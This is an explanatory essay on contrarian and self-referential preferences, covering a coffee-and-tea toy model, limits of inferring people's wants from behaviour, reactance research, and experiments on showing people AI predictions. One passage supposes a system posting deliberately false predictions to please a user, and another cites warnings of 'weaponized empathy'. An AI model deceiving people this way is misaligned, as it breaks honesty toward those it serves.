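# Contrarian and self-referential preferences, and whether any model of a person can capture them

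## Predicting a person and learning what the person wants

A contrarian preference is a preference for acting differently from what someone has predicted, described or advised. A self-referential preference is partly about a description, prediction or model of itself, as when a person wants coffee but also wants nobody to have worked that out. Both kinds cause problems for forecasters, because people may change their behaviour when they hear the forecast, and for builders of AI systems that infer what people want, because people may object to the inference. The best-known literary example is the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who would rather harm himself than be predictable.

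In a small example, Vera chooses each evening between coffee, which is worth 3 to her, and tea, which is worth 2. Before she chooses, a system posts a card in her kitchen naming the drink it predicts. Vera likes to prove the card wrong and gains a bonus, c, whenever she does.

| Card | Value of coffee to Vera | Value of tea to Vera | Her choice if c = 0.5 | Her choice if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
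| "coffee" | 3 | 2 + c | coffee (3 against 2.5) | tea (4 against 3) |
| "tea" | 3 + c | 2 | coffee (3.5 against 2) | coffee (5 against 2) |

When c = 0.5, Vera takes coffee whichever card the system posts, so the card "coffee" is true. When c = 2, she takes tea if the card reads "coffee" and coffee if it reads "tea", so the system cannot post a true card.

The change comes when c exceeds 1, the gap between her taste for coffee and her taste for tea. Under the card "tea", both her taste and the bonus favor coffee, so she takes coffee whatever the size of c. Under the card "coffee", she must give up 1 unit of taste to get the bonus, so she switches to tea only if c exceeds 1. At exactly c = 1 she is indifferent, and the card "coffee" is correct only if she happens to choose coffee. When c is below 1, she takes coffee under either card, so a mild contrarian is as easy to forecast in public as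 anyone else.

### Announced and sealed predictions

The card is an announced prediction, which the person sees before acting. A sealed prediction is also made before the person acts, but is hidden from them until afterwards. Suppose that c = 2 and that Vera's neighbour knows this. The neighbour sees the card "coffee" on the wall, writes "tea" on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. The neighbour can predict Vera's choice this way every night and always be right. Vera's behaviour is perfectly regular, and the system fails only because it has to show her its prediction before she acts.

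The neighbour knows Vera's response function r, the rule that gives what a person does for each message they might see. With c = 0.5, r("coffee") and r("tea") are both coffee. With c = 2, r("coffee") is tea and r("tea") is coffee. A blank card is also a message, and since it gives her nothing to contradict, she takes coffee for its taste. An announced prediction p is true exactly when r(p) = p. Only the "coffee" card is true for the mild Vera, and neither prediction is true for the determined Vera. A diagonal argument (a proof that builds an item differing from every entry on a list) extends this result well beyond two drinks.

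Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses a similar idea from statistics, the "distribution map", which is a function from a published predictor to the distribution of outcomes that follows its publication. Perdomo lets the outcome depend on the forecast in any way, including sudden jumps, but keeps the person's background features fixed. This fits Vera, whose drink changes with the card while her tastes stay the same. Perdomo calls a forecast self-negating when outcomes move away from it.

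### Utility functions, reward functions and planners

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists have long inferred these numbers from people's choices, a method called revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this method relies on theorems, the most famous by von Neumann and Morgenstern. These theorems show that a utility function can represent any ordering of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality.

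Whether Vera has a utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. If the only outcomes are "coffee" and "tea", no pair of numbers fits the Vera with c = 2, because she picks tea over coffee on some evenings and coffee over tea on others. If an outcome is a drink together with the card on the wall, the four values in the table are her utility function, and she maximises it every evening.

A reward function scores outcomes by how much an observer thinks the person wants them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), it assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of a situation and an act. For Vera, the situation is the card and the act is the drink, and dividing every number in the table by 5 brings the values into this range. Researchers usually treat a person's reward function as her utility function in another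 notation. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) contains the objection that, in human psychology, reward is part of what generates preferences, whereas the usual methods recover the total value a person places on an outcome. The 4 that Vera places on defiant tea is such a total, and it doesn't explain how she came to enjoy defiance.

The planner is the rule by which a person is assumed to turn a reward function, which represents what the person wants, into actions. It includes the person's errors and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Vera's response function is a policy in this sense, with the possible cards as the situations. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) makes explicit that researchers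 have to choose the type of planner before they infer anything.

The choice matters a great deal for someone like Vera. One account of her combines the table, at c = 2, with a planner that always picks the higher value. Another gives her a reward of 3 for coffee and 2 for tea whatever the card, with a planner that takes the other drink when she sees her favourite predicted. Both accounts yield the same drink under every card. On the first, Vera wants to defy the card and gets what she wants. On the second, she makes a mistake whenever the card is "coffee", and a helpful system should find a way to get her coffee.

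Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it is given. They also assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Such an observer can predict every act and has nothing more to learn by watching, but still cannot tell what the person wants. A system needs Vera's response function to predict her, but it can infer her reward function, and so learn what she wants, only by assuming something about her planner.

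### How a system learns what a person wants

In value learning, an AI system uses a person's behaviour, statements or feedback to infer what the person wants. The standard method for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function behind the behaviour it observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

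In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe two limits of the method. It assumes that the person acts approximately optimally, which is false of, say, a film viewer who is still trying out genres before settling on thrillers. It also cannot recover the exact reward function. Their own results concern a person who learns by experience, so that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. A system that repeats her last act in each situation will choose about as well for her as she does for herself, but no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the sizes of her rewards. Similarly, observing a perfectly consistent Vera for two evenings, one under each card, is enough to predict everything she will do, but gives no way to tell c = 2 from c = 20.

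Random errors in Vera's choices help a system infer the relative strength of her preferences. The usual model of such errors is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency. Suppose she values defying the card at c = 2, prefers coffee to tea by g = 1, and has β = 1. Under the card "coffee" she takes tea on about 73% of evenings, and under the card "tea" she takes coffee on about 95%. The natural logarithms of the odds are 1 and 3, which in the model equal β(c − g) and β(c + g). Half their sum gives βc = 2 and half their difference gives βg = 1, so a system that records both the cards and the drinks can work out that defying the card matters to Vera twice as much as the difference between the drinks. It can't determine the absolute sizes of these values, because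 doubling every value and halving β would produce the same frequencies.

All this holds only if Vera's errors are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. If Vera's defiance is a reflex, the same arithmetic will lead us to mistake it for something she wants.

People's statements and feedback are also evidence of what they want. Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a scoring function under which the choices people made are likely. Commercial services gather a wider range of data. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) lists likes, comments and viewing among the thousands of signals Facebook uses to infer a user's interests, and introduces tools that let users write what they want to see more or less of.

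More kinds of evidence can also conflict in more ways. Vera may say that she loves coffee and then drink tea five evenings in a row. According to *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on such conflicts, a system designed to assume that people know their true reward and pursue it has no principled way to choose between trusting what she says and trusting what she does. Asking her again is an imperfect solution, because the choice of question can influence her answer.

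The process produces a scoring rule, typically a long list of numerical weights. A service uses it to rank films or posts, and a developer uses it to train a model. Neither use requires showing the person the rule, but there are reasons to do so.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a way to put a preference model's inferences into ordinary language so that people can correct them. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and on films with 449. Participants each made 20 choices between two options. In two of the three conditions, they also saw after each choice what the model would infer from it, such as that they love emotional depth in a film. Some could only keep or remove each inference, while others could change its strength on a five-step scale.

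On the dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences raised the model's accuracy on unseen choices by 4.5 percentage points, and the five-step scale raised it by 2.3. On films, the scale raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences did not improve it. The film group still clearly preferred the summaries that incorporated their edits. A person's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it predicts her choices better.

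Companies also have commercial reasons. Amazon's "About You" page, introduced in May 2026, lists what the company's AI has inferred about a customer from purchases, reviews, wishlists and conversations with its Alexa assistant. Creative Bloq's *Amazon's 'About You' section is quietly roasting users, and people love it* reports that entries can be as specific as whether customers "engage in serious coffee brewing". Customers can edit or remove the entries, and the writer suspects that Amazon is being open partly to win trust. TechRadar's *Spotify's Taste Profile must've been a victory* describes how Spotify listeners can likewise read and correct the service's interpretation of their taste, and Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) presents a similar tool for topics.

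People may also want a system's description of them for its own sake. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, showed 20 people the values that an AI system had inferred from about a month of their casual chats. Participants praised the description as a kind of mirror, but objected when the system read too much into a passing remark or relied on a stereotype. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues therefore warned of "weaponized empathy", in which a system's apparent understanding of people is used to deceive or misdirect them.

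A profile shown to the person it describes is also a message to that person, so it is an input to their response function. Most entries describe a lasting taste and don't predict a particular act. But a customer who reads that she is a serious coffee brewer and buys a teapot out of annoyance is responding to the description as Vera responds to the card. The system may then record the teapot as new evidence of what she likes.

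### Description, announcement and satisfaction

Describing a contrarian preference, satisfying it, and truthfully announcing a prediction based on it are separate problems that are easy to confuse. For the Vera with c = 2, the first two are possible and the third is not.

The table describes her completely. It would stay true even if the system pinned it to the kitchen wall, because her bonus depends on the drink named on the card, and the table does not single one out. The neighbour with the envelope uses the same description and is right each time, so the failure of every card does not show that her preferences are unstable or beyond modelling.

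If the card says "coffee", Vera drinks tea in defiance, for a satisfaction of 4. If it is blank, she drinks coffee, for 3. If it says "tea", she drinks coffee and also gets the bonus for defiance, for 5. The system can therefore give her the best possible evening every time by deliberately posting a false prediction. The conflict is smaller for the mild Vera, who gets 3 from the true card "coffee" and would get 3.5 from the false card "tea". Even when a true card exists, a designer who wants the system to be accurate would post a different card from one who wants it to please Vera.

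This assumes Vera enjoys the bonus just as much once she realises the system posts "tea" to please her. If she minds being humoured, she has a preference about the system's model of her preferences, and the table needs more rows to include it.

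## Kinds of contrarian preference and how to tell them apart

Vera's bonus c measures how much she gains by proving the card wrong, but it leaves out why she gains anything. People defy predictions for at least five reasons. They may want to keep a rival guessing, defend a freedom, differ from other people, escape a label, or disprove whatever someone has said about them. An observer who sees only that the card read "coffee" and Vera chose tea can't tell which reason she had.

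### Five definitions

Strategic unpredictability means hiding one's next move from a rival who would benefit from knowing it. The person doesn't object to being predictable in itself. For example, a poker player who varies her bluffs is still happy to tell her family when she will be home.

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that feels threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. If Vera takes the word "coffee" on the card as an instruction, she may drink tea to show that the choice is still hers.

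The need for uniqueness is the wish to differ from other people. The psychologists C. R. Snyder and Howard Fromkin, who developed the idea in the 1970s, thought most people want to be moderately different and dislike seeing themselves as just like everyone else. Suppose Vera doesn't care about the card, but gains u times the share of her neighbours who take the other drink. If 80% of them drink coffee, coffee is worth 3 + 0.2u to her and tea is worth 2 + 0.8u, so she takes tea once u exceeds about 1.67. At u = 2 she takes tea under either card, so the card "tea" is true and she has no reason to mind it. It is similarly easy to make a correct public forecast about a listener who drops every band as soon as it becomes popular.

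Refusal of a category means rejecting a label even when it fits. The person may do this without changing her behavior. Vera could drink coffee every evening and still resent the system for calling her a coffee person.

Someone with a purely self-referential preference wants to make false whatever anyone says about them. Vera, from the earlier table, has this preference, since her bonus depends only on a mismatch between the card and the cup. She doesn't care who wrote the card, how politely they wrote it, or what the neighbours are drinking.

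### What sets off reactance

Psychologists have studied reactance in far more detail than the purely self-referential wish. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), divides Brehm's theory into four steps. A person has a freedom, something threatens or eliminates it, reactance arises, and the person tries to restore the freedom. An act counts as a freedom only if the person knows about it and feels able to do it. A ban eliminates a freedom, while an attempt at persuasion only threatens it. Even a kindness can be a threat if it brings pressure to return the favour.

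A prediction is not a ban or a request, so the theory applies to Vera only if she reads something more into the card, such as a hint about what she ought to drink or a sign that somebody regards the matter as settled. Two people who disagree about what the card is for can therefore react to it differently.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when a larger proportion of a person's freedoms was threatened, and when no other act would meet the same need as the threatened one. Few researchers have tested either idea. The evidence on how messages are worded is better. Severe threats and an obvious intention to persuade both increase reactance, and "must" or "should" provokes more than "perhaps" or "possibly". In a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, strongly worded messages against alcohol led college students to drink more than mild messages did.

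People also feel threatened more readily by someone who has power over them or speaks as an expert than by a peer. They react less when a message offers two ways of complying instead of one, or ends with a reminder that they are free to refuse. Such reminders sometimes fail or backfire, particularly when they are very short or the message was already gentle. Still, a card reading "coffee, but please yourself" should calm a reactant Vera, while a purely self-referential Vera would still choose tea.

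A person's state of mind also affects how strongly they react. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted about equally to controlling and supportive messages. Brehm's later *motivational intensity theory* holds that effort rises with the difficulty of an act until the act looks impossible. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, use this to explain why people resist a restriction more strongly just before it takes effect than afterwards.

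An earlier annoyance can weaken or strengthen the response to a later one. In the "reactance decoy" effect, people vent their irritation on one message and then accept the next more easily. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed a "reactive spiral", in which a first threat leaves people more sensitive to a second. The two ideas are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the first irritation has died down. So a contrarian's response to tonight's card may depend partly on what happened with yesterday's.

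### Restoring freedom without doing the opposite

Doing the forbidden thing is the most visible response, and psychologists call it the boomerang effect. Engs and Hanson reported in 1989 that underage college students in the United States drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also try to restore a freedom less directly, by encouraging friends to do what they can't do themselves or by watching them do it. They may also turn against whoever made the threat. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* distinguishes this from disparaging the object itself. The restricted act often becomes more attractive too, whether or not the person does it. If nothing restores the freedom, the person may give up and stop feeling reactance.

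If Vera is reactant, she could drink her coffee and then spend the evening complaining about the system. An observer who recorded only whether she drank the coffee would think she was satisfied. Complaining can't satisfy a purely self-referential wish, because it doesn't make the prediction on the card false.

Schumpe and Leander use goal systems theory to explain why forbidden things attract people. In this theory, the mental links between an act and the goals it serves share a limited total strength, so an act that harms one goal seems especially effective for another. Ice cream looks more enjoyable because it is bad for a diet, and drugs look more exciting to a teenager because her parents forbid them. In a pilot study by Schumpe, warnings about the harm of a behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to engage in it but strongly committed people more willing.

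Schumpe and Leander conclude that persuaders should offer another way of reaching the same goal. If Vera is reactant, that might mean letting her choose the cups or switch off the card. Their evidence comes largely from research on risk-taking and political violence, so applying it to predictions is still conjecture.

### Measuring reactance

Researchers measure reactance both as a trait, a lasting tendency to see one's freedoms as under threat, and as a passing state. Hong and Page published the best-known trait questionnaire, which has 14 items, in 1989, and Hong and Faedda published further work on it in 1996. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, an online trial with 4,013 participants, used an 11-item version. The 11 items cover emotional responses to restricted choice, reactance to compliance, resistance to influence and reactance to advice.

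The items don't all concern the same thing, so two people with the same total may have little in common. "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" fits Brehm's definition. "I find contradicting others stimulating" would be true of a purely self-referential contrarian who feels no threat. Another item is about getting angry when someone holds up another person as a role model. That anger could equally come from a need for uniqueness.

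Statistical work on the scale also raises doubts about what the total means. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues describe a 2001 analysis that called for major revisions to the scale, and a 2020 one in which a single underlying factor explained little of the variation in answers. Scores correlate with anger and depression, and Miron and Brehm suspected that trait scales might measure only emotion. However, Soveri and colleagues found in 2024 that a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory produced more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only in people with high trait scores. The trait scales therefore seem to predict who will react to pressure, even if they can't separate the five kinds of contrarian.

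Brehm originally thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. But in 2005 Dillard and Shen measured it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, an approach that a later meta-analysis supported. *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* (Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2015) presented a questionnaire covering the experience of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. Researchers at LMU Munich have since proposed the Psychological Reactance Process Model, which separates the emotional and cognitive parts of the reaction.

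Schumpe and Leander object that these measures capture thoughts and feelings, so the claim that reactance is a motive remains largely an assumption. They cite two reviews that called for more research on the motivation behind it, Steindl, Jonas and colleagues' *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015) and Rosenberg and Siegel's *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory: Do Not Read This Article* (2018). The reliance on anger is still useful in practice. If Vera cheerfully defies the card every night, she will score low on state reactance, and an observer should look for another explanation.

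### Whether it matters who is predicting

A general wish to be unpredictable would show up no matter whom people were dealing with. *Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters* (Ybarra, Keller and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this wish depends on the relationship. Participants took part in a competitive or cooperative situation, then drew the flight path of a moth in what was supposedly a separate study. Those in the competitive condition drew more variable and less predictable paths. In a second study, people who expected to compete rated themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead.

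The two experiments involved about 200 students, according to *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010), a University of Michigan press release. The release describes a "natural aversion to being predicted" and warns marketers against showing off their predictions. The experiments better support its other claim, that the aversion depends on whether people are competing or cooperating, but they don't show whether competition made people more evasive or cooperation made them less so. The moth drawings are still a useful measure, because the participants had nothing to gain by confusing anyone about a moth. Their evasiveness seems to have carried over from the competition without being planned.

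Distrust appears to have a similar effect. In *Outgroup primes induce unpredictability tendencies under conditions of distrust* (2013), researchers flashed reminders of participants' own racial group or another one too briefly for them to notice. Reminders of the other group made people more unpredictable, but only if they generally distrusted others. One experiment measured unpredictability by self-report and another by the judgement of independent coders. A third experiment used rival universities and manipulated distrust directly, with the same result. Subliminal priming has a poor replication record, so these findings deserve less weight than the moth drawings.

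De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, studied a contest in which unpredictability has clear strategic value. An attacker and a defender each start a round with 10 points and simultaneously decide how many to spend. If the attacker spends more, she takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they did not spend. In either case, both lose the points they spent.

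A player who always spends the same amount can be exploited. A defender who always spends 4, for example, will lose the other 6 to an attacker who spends 5. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the defender spends y points with probability 1/(10 − y) for each y from 0 to 5, and 6 points the rest of the time. If the attacker raises her bid from y to y + 1, she also beats a defender who spends y, which wins her 10 − y points with probability 1/(10 − y). The extra point therefore brings back one point on average, so every bid from 0 to 6 earns her the same average payoff and she has no pattern to exploit. In equilibrium, she spends nothing 40% of the time and spreads the rest over bids of 1 to 6.

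De Dreu and colleagues first reanalysed nine laboratory experiments with 650 participants.

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending in equilibrium | 2.62 | 3.38 |
| Average spending observed | 4.40 | 5.24 |
| Variance of spending in equilibrium | 6.12 | 3.68 |

Attackers and defenders both spent more than they should have, and attackers varied their bids more, by a little under half a standard deviation. Attackers whose bids varied more won more often but earned slightly less. In a second study, 200 people saw five rounds of real play and guessed the bid in the sixth. They were right about 25% of the time for attackers and 23% for defenders, compared with 9% for random guessing among the 11 possible bids.

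In the third study, 27 men played 60 rounds as attackers and 60 as defenders, in sessions about a week apart. The same men varied their bids more when attacking, which is direct evidence that role affects variability. Men with more testosterone before the contest were also more variable as attackers but not as defenders, and this pattern recurred in a fourth study of 53 pairs over 90 rounds. De Dreu and colleagues interpret it as a desire to win at any cost. But they measured the hormone rather than administering it, so the link may have another cause, and they did not preregister the studies. They also conclude in the abstract that variable attackers made defenders more physically aroused, but their regressions for the fourth study show the reverse, with attackers' arousal rising when defenders were variable.

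Strategy may explain the difference between the roles. De Dreu and Gross had argued earlier that attackers gain by mismatching the other side's effort, while defenders gain by matching it. Attackers therefore have more reason to be unpredictable. But strategy doesn't explain why the more variable attackers were willing to earn less, and some of them may have enjoyed winning for its own sake.

The moth drawings and the contests suggest that most people's wish to be unpredictable depends on the situation, especially on whether the other party is an opponent. They can't rule out a minority who want to falsify every prediction. The researchers didn't show participants a prediction of their own behaviour in either case, so a purely self-referential contrarian would have had nothing to contradict.

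### A diagnostic table

An observer can tell the five kinds apart by varying who makes a prediction and who sees it. Suppose each person would take coffee if there were no card. The announced cards also give a reason, such as "coffee, because you are a coffee person". The "true" card names the drink the person would have taken without it, although announcing it may make it false. The last column is for a card that makes the same prediction about everyone in the building.

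| Kind | Sealed: "coffee" | Announced and true: "coffee" | Announced and false: "tea" | From a friend: "coffee" | Shared with a crowd: "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic unpredictability | Varies the drink if a rival may hold the envelope | Tea, if a rival has bet on coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Tea, if a rival has bet on coffee |
| Reactance | Coffee | Tea if the card feels like pressure, or coffee with a complaint | Coffee, perhaps with more relish | Usually coffee | Tea if the card feels like a rule |
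| Need for uniqueness | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Tea |
| Refusal of a category | Coffee | Coffee, but disputes the label | Coffee, but disputes the label | Coffee, but disputes the label | Coffee, with a stronger objection to the label |
| Purely self-referential wish | Coffee | Tea | Coffee | Tea | Tea |

Most of these entries follow from the definitions and still need testing. The friend column has the best evidence. Ybarra and colleagues found less evasiveness in cooperative settings, and other researchers have found less reactance to peers.

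The false card doesn't help distinguish the kinds, because everyone drinks coffee. The friend's card is best for identifying a purely self-referential contrarian, the only one certain to take tea. The crowd's card is the best test for a need for uniqueness, if the person ignored the same prediction when it concerned only her.

People with mixed motives can mislead an observer. Suppose that defending her freedom is worth 0.6 to Vera and differing from her neighbours is also worth 0.6. Together these outweigh her preference for coffee, which is worth 1, so she takes tea. If the observer removes the pressure on her to choose coffee, she goes back to it, and reactance looks like the whole explanation. But she would also go back to coffee if the observer removed the neighbours and left the pressure in place. To find both motives, the observer has to test them separately and measure how strongly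 she prefers one drink to the other, for instance by how much money it would take to change her choice.

### Hard cases

A teenager defies her parents but does whatever her friends expect. Reactance fits her better than a purely self-referential preference or a need for uniqueness, since her parents have power over her and her friends don't. Her friends' predictions about her come true, and she has little need to be unique, at least among them. Schumpe and Leander add that reactance can make people more open to peer influence when peers offer a way to rebel. Going along with her friends would then be part of how she defies her parents, and her friends should lose some of their influence when her parents lift a ban. If they keep all of it, she may like what they like.

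She might also be acting strategically. A teenager who expects her parents to stop her from going to a party has good reason to hide her plans, even if she feels no urge to defy her parents. We can tell the difference by looking at what she does once they can no longer interfere. A strategic teenager will then tell them where she is going, while a reactant one may deliberately go somewhere they dislike.

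A second person is generous and knows it, but objects when a colleague calls her "the generous one". Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues note that even a positive label such as "mother" can provoke reactance if it feels limiting. She may fear that the label obliges her to keep giving, in which case she should relax if the colleague adds that nobody expects anything of her. If she would accept a description of her own particular habits but not a word that fits thousands of people, she more likely wants to feel unique. If she is just being modest, she should object less in private. If she objects to every version of the label, whoever uses it and whatever it implies, she is refusing the category itself. She may still go on giving, so a system could predict her donations perfectly and yet offend her by describing them.

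The narrator of *Notes from Underground* is harder to classify. His constant talk of freedom suggests reactance, but the freedom he defends is the freedom to act against any calculation of what he will do, and he claims that people would go mad on purpose to keep it. Any prediction threatens that freedom, even a kindly worded one or a sealed one he knows exists. Telling him that he is free to choose would not help if the speaker had already worked out his choice. When the freedom he wants is to be unpredictable, reactance and the purely self-referential wish lead to the same behaviour for every announced prediction.

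## What people do when shown a prediction or a label of themselves

The people who drew moths or bid against each other were never told what anyone expected them to do. Other researchers have told participants that a test or a computer can predict them, or given them a description of their own character, and then recorded their choices. Some people act against what they are told and others act in line with it. If researchers report only the average, these opposite responses can cancel out and make both groups look indifferent.

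### Predicting taste in card designs

In 1975, Hannah, Hannah and Wattie gave people a personality test and asked them to make a series of choices between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters told them that the test predicted their remaining choices, and that its accuracy was low, medium or high. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) report in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* that people who were told the accuracy was medium or high chose the opposite of the prediction more often than people who were told it was low. The experimenters had deceived them about both the predictions and the accuracy, and paid everyone the same amount.

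People were paid the same whatever they chose, so all they could lose by defying the test was a design they might have liked slightly better. In Vera's terms, the gap between the two options was probably close to zero, so even a tiny bonus for defiance would have been enough to change a choice. The experiment is evidence that some people like to prove a prediction wrong, but it doesn't show that they would give up much to do so.

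Vera's table gives her the same bonus for defying any card, but the effect of claimed accuracy suggests that the bonus might depend on how accurate the card claims to be. Suppose the bonus is 2 times the claimed accuracy, and she still prefers coffee to tea by 1. If a "coffee" card claims 90% accuracy, defying it is worth 1.8, so she takes tea. If it claims 40%, defying it is worth 0.8, so she takes coffee. A forecaster who claims high accuracy would then make her harder to predict.

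### Predicting generosity

Gorny and colleagues used real predictions and choices that cost money. Their study used the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. They trained a classifier on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used facts such as a person's age, gender, education, income and religiosity to predict whether the person would give up to 25% of the money, between 25% and 50%, or more than half.

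The classifier was right 61.7% of the time in testing, compared with 33.3% for a random guess among the three ranges. But roughly 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate. Participants read only that the tool improved on a random guess by 85.1%, and some may have thought this meant it was right 85% of the time.

The 754 participants, from the United States and Britain, decided how to divide 200 points worth a penny each. Everyone read about the tool. One group read that they would not receive a prediction, and another saw a prediction such as "between 51 and 100 points". Participants in a third group were each matched with one of three human "experts", who had tried the tool beforehand and decided whether participants would see their predictions. Two of the experts approved the tool. Participants matched with the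 third expert read that the expert had not found it helpful and had decided against showing them a prediction.

| What participants saw | Average share given | Average deviation from the predicted range, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% | −2.9 |
| A prediction from the tool | 31.5% | −4.3 |
| A prediction approved by an expert | 31.7% | −4.2 |
| A notice that an expert had withheld the prediction | 29.1% | −6.9 |

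The classifier made a prediction for everyone, whether or not they saw it. A gift's deviation from the prediction is zero if it falls inside the predicted range and negative if it falls below. Seeing a prediction did not significantly move gifts out of the range, but it reduced giving by a little over 4 percentage points, more than a tenth of what people gave without seeing one.

People can give less after seeing a prediction without defying it. Someone who reads "between 51 and 100 points" and gives 60 instead of 90 is still within the predicted range. Among the 460 people whose gifts fell inside the predicted range, those who saw the tool's prediction gave 5.4 percentage points less than those in the no-prediction group. Gorny and colleagues tested one possible reason, that seeing the range made a smaller gift seem acceptable, and found no significant differences between the groups in what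 people thought others gave or considered appropriate.

The researchers had expected defiance because people like to believe they have free will. In their model, a person who gives a share x of the money has utility

U = u(x) − αx + v(p),

where u(x) is the satisfaction of giving, αx is the cost, and v(p) is the pleasure of believing with probability p that one's choices are free. If a forecast names exactly the share she would have chosen anyway, giving that share is evidence that she is predictable, so p falls. Choosing something else raises p. A forecast that is already wrong gives her less reason to change her mind, just as the determined Vera keeps to coffee under the card "tea".

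The model explains Vera's bonus but not why giving fell. Giving slightly more than the share a person likes best is almost as unappealing to them as giving slightly less, and both are evidence of freedom, so some people should have become more generous. Gorny and colleagues also expect people who believe more firmly in free will to deviate more. That can't hold at every level of belief, because someone who is already certain they have free will has no need to prove it by deviating.

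### Trait reactance and the withheld prediction

The researchers looked separately at the 346 people who scored above their group's median on trait reactance. Among them, those who saw the tool's prediction deviated 3.6 percentage points further downward than those who received no prediction. There was no significant effect in the less reactant half. This looks like defiance among the people most prone to it, and Gorny and colleagues regard reactance as a key mechanism.

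The split was exploratory, however, and a significant result in one half but not the other does not show that the halves differ. Participants also filled in the reactance questionnaire after making their decisions, so the experience of being predicted may have affected their answers.

The people whose prediction an expert had withheld are a bigger problem for this explanation. Like the no-prediction group, they saw no prediction to defy, yet they gave significantly less. The main difference between the two groups was a notice about an expert's decision. In the more reactant half, the people whose prediction was withheld also deviated 6.5 percentage points further downward than the no-prediction group, the largest difference of any condition.

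That notice may have annoyed people by denying them something the experiment had led them to expect. This could be a form of reactance, but not reactance to being predicted. Gorny and colleagues suggest that participants were responding to unkindness with unkindness, although the person who lost money was a stranger, not the expert. The withheld group did not give significantly less than people who saw an approved prediction, so it is uncertain which of those two groups would generally give less. But if people give less both when they see a prediction and when someone refuses to show them one, lower giving is a poor measure of defiance.

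Gorny and colleagues think their experiment may understate the effect of predictions, because many participants saw wrong predictions, the predicted ranges were wide, and people who sign up for online studies may mind being analysed less than most. These are reasons to repeat the experiment with a better classifier. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and released the results as a working paper.

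### Choosing a box after a hidden prediction

A prediction can also change people's behaviour when they don't know what it is. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people in four studies, using a version of Newcomb's problem from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Participants know the rule but not the prediction, and their choice can't change what is already in the box.

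| | Box B contains $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column. Taking only Box B makes sense to someone who sees her own choice as evidence of what the system predicted. If she thinks the system is right with probability q, she expects 3q dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from both, so she expects more from Box B alone when q is greater than two thirds.

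In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had set the contents. In the second, with 601 people, 45% did so with an AI system and 15.3% with a random generator. Exchanging brief messages with the AI beforehand made no significant difference.

In the two studies combined, the odds of taking only Box B were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so 45% means odds of 0.82 and 15.3% means odds of 0.18. Naito and Shirado estimate that participants' choices cost them between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they would have earned by always taking both boxes. The loss is larger if Box B is empty, because the dollar they gave up was then all they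 could have won.

Belief in the system's accuracy does not fully explain this. Participants in the second study thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, below the two-thirds threshold, so they should have expected $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both. People who took only Box B did not give significantly higher estimates than the others, but they were more willing to take risks and knew more about AI.

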